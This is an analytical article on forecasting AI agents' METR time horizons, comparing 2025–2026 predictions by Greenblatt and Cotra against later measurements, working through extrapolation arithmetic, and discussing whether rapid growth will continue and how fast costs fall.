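In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt writes that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, but Greenblatt thought the faster pace might come from a single step up with o3. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, half a year after the date he had considered.

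He then forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that pace, they would grow from GPT-5's level to about 16 hours by 20 November 2026, or to 24 hours if GPT-5's level is taken from METR's later estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes. Both figures are too low, since METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours on that date.

### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra, who came third in the survey of 421 forecasters, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

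By 5 March Cotra considered her December figure much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, already halfway to that figure. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it.

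Faisal reports that METR's latest time horizon, for GPT-6 Astra, is about a work week. Forty hours is 1.7 times Cotra's January median, at the upper edge of her range, and less than half her March guess. Even if the best horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be only about 52 hours on 31 December. Cotra was right that her January number was too low, but she seems to have overcorrected when she raised it so much in response to one new model. Greenblatt made the opposite mistake after GPT-5, sharply lowering his expectations just before growth exceeded them.

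Neither of Cotra's numbers is far outside the possible error in METR's. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error, which would put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

A forecaster can also predict a new model's horizon from its other benchmark scores. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, did this on 7 April, a month before METR published its result. He fitted a line relating combined benchmark scores to METR's horizons for 14 reasoning models and predicted 16 hours for Claude Mythos. METR's result of "at least 16 hours" agrees with the forecast, but its tasks were too easy to show whether the true figure was 17 hours or 50.

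The AI 2027 scenario now looks late on one measure and early on another. According to the AI Futures Project, the 80% horizon would have to reach about three work weeks by the end of 2026 for events to stay on the scenario's schedule. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes, it would have had to double every six or seven weeks. METR's November figure is one work week at 50% success, and the 80% horizon must be shorter, so it will almost certainly not reach three work weeks by the end of the year.

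AI 2027 also predicts that AI will speed up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged progress toward this to be behind schedule. But in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of AI 2027. The estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company.

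### Choosing the years, the curve and the success rate

An extrapolation depends heavily on which years of data it uses. By the end of January 2026, METR had published several doubling times that a forecaster could apply to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The table shows the best horizon that three of them would have implied for November 2026, a year after that model's release.

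| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Projection for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 90 hours |

The forecast from the trend since 2023 came closest to the 40 hours METR measured. That may be partly luck, because METR used new tasks whose lengths are mostly estimates. A trend based on recent years better reflects how companies train models today, but it includes fewer models, so one unusually strong release can change the slope a lot.

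Forecasters must also choose a curve. METR uses an exponential, in which every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last, because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Cotra points out that a team can split a month-long project into parts but can hardly share the work of debugging one failing test. A year-long software project may be little more than a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could work as a team on projects of any length, with some acting as managers.

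Cotra thinks dividing a large project into independent parts probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Greenblatt also expects growth to become faster than exponential eventually, but he thinks this is unlikely to make a big difference before agents succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time.

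Long tasks could also slow training down. A commenter on the forum version of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that a model learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months for a single attempt. That is probably too pessimistic, because agents are usually faster than people. Eight months of human work is about 1,300 hours, and an agent eight times as fast, running day and night, would finish in a week, though that is still a long time for one training example.

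The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate can move a forecast by a year or more. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon. The 80% horizon would need 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold, which would take 12 months at one doubling every 3.6 months and almost two years at one every seven months. METR expects the two horizons to grow at similar rates, which would keep this delay constant. But for GPT-5 the ratio was only about 5.5, according to the figures in tdo's thread. METR changed its tasks and its fitting method between the two measurements, so it isn't clear that the gap has really widened.

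Greenblatt pays most attention to 80% success on month-long tasks, the point at which he thinks automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. In August 2025 he gave AI a 25% chance of reaching it by the start of 2028, since that would require the 80% horizon to double every 96 days. If the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since GPT-5's 25 minutes, which is METR's latest pace, and keeps doing so, it will reach a month around March 2028.

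### Projecting a 40-hour horizon

If today's horizon is h hours and it doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

h × 2^(m/d)

A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 7 months grows in 12 months to 40 × 2^1.71, or about 130 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows to 40 × 2^3.33, or about 400 hours. The last row of the table shows an invented case in which the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

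| Growth | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 580 hours | About 55,000 hours |

After one year, the doubling time matters more than the shape of the curve. The first two rows differ by a factor of three (about three work weeks and ten), while the last two differ by less than half. After two years the shape matters far more, with one curve reaching about two years of human work and the accelerating curve reaching 27 years. The accelerating curve would also reach an infinite horizon after 36 months, so small assumptions about acceleration can produce dramatic forecasts.

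Any of these projections could fail because the starting figure is wrong. With an error of a factor of 2.3, 400 hours could be anything from 175 to 930. Progress might also follow the trend without anyone being able to confirm it. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted that few of its tasks were still beyond the latest models, and in November Kinniment and colleagues warned that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

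Some doublings are also harder than others, as Nguyen and Fithian found for shorter tasks, and nobody knows yet whether going from 40 hours to 400 will be easy or hard.

### Will the fast trend last?

One reason to expect a slowdown is that the recent pace may be largely due to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which companies can't repeat indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that a company uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning. Multiplying that part by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the total, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's overall computing power.

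Greenblatt added that returns from reinforcement learning might diminish if the underlying model stayed the same. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, already seemed to be delivering less than it used to, and he suspected that GPT-5's pretrained model wasn't much better than those of its predecessors. He thought companies had not been scaling up reinforcement learning for long enough to be confident that it would continue to produce gains. A commenter on the forum version of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* likewise attributed the doubling time of about four months to easy gains from reinforcement learning on code, and to letting models compute for longer on each task. The commenter still expected the fast trend to continue for a while, but not to speed up again.

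The opposing argument is that AI now does enough of the research to keep the pace up. Cotra reasons that a company improving its models at twice the old rate uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it needs more and more research labour just to maintain its speed. It can't hire people fast enough, but better models can supply the labour, and if they supply more than enough, progress accelerates further. She writes that simply extending that acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year.

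Her own formula shows why this might not happen. If the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, going from two to four times the old rate means raising the labour uplift from 4 to 16, and further if ideas get harder to find. Computing power for experiments could also run short. The AI Futures Project expects growth in both training computation and the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress, leaving aside AI's help. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

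The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's latest results, the longest time horizon grew by a factor of about 7.5 in a year, compared with 3.3 under the old trend of doubling every seven months. This is evidence against forecasts that growth would return to the old trend in 2026. It doesn't show why growth stayed fast, because companies may just have had room to scale up reinforcement learning for another year.

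METR's work at Anthropic gives some support to the idea that AI's help matters. If it does, companies that get more help should improve faster, and METR estimates a larger speed-up for Anthropic alone than for all companies together. But Anthropic could also be ahead for other reasons, such as more computing power.

Both arguments are strongest for work that a computer can check because, as Newsroom America reports, reinforcement learning is harder to apply to other work. Naam calculates that the 80% horizons in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Someone could therefore forecast METR's chart correctly and still predict poorly what agents do in a company.

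### The falling cost of a given score

Agents are also getting cheaper at any fixed level of ability. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every 3.2 months. Some costs fell much faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

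If the same rate holds for coding agents, the $251 that Claude Opus 4.7 needed to rebuild the gotree toolkit would fall to about $19 in a year and $1.50 in two. Claude Fable 5.2's average of $7.51 per task at high effort on the Coding Agent Index would fall to 58 cents in a year. But the estimate covers benchmarks in general, and a company can sometimes match an old score cheaply by tuning a small model for that benchmark. The price of equally good results on unfamiliar work may fall more slowly.

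People's time doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Suppose a programmer who costs her employer $100 an hour spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its result. Her time costs $25 and the agent costs $7.51. If the agent's price falls 13-fold, the total drops by only 21%, from $32.51 to $25.58.

The savings are much larger where a computer can check the result, because the user can buy 13 attempts for the old price of one. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 13 attempts if the attempts were independent, though in practice they are not.

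Users' bills may not fall even as the work gets cheaper. The 13-fold fall in price applies to a level of ability that earlier models had already reached, and many users switch to the newest model or give agents longer tasks. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, roughly quadrupled between August and October 2026.
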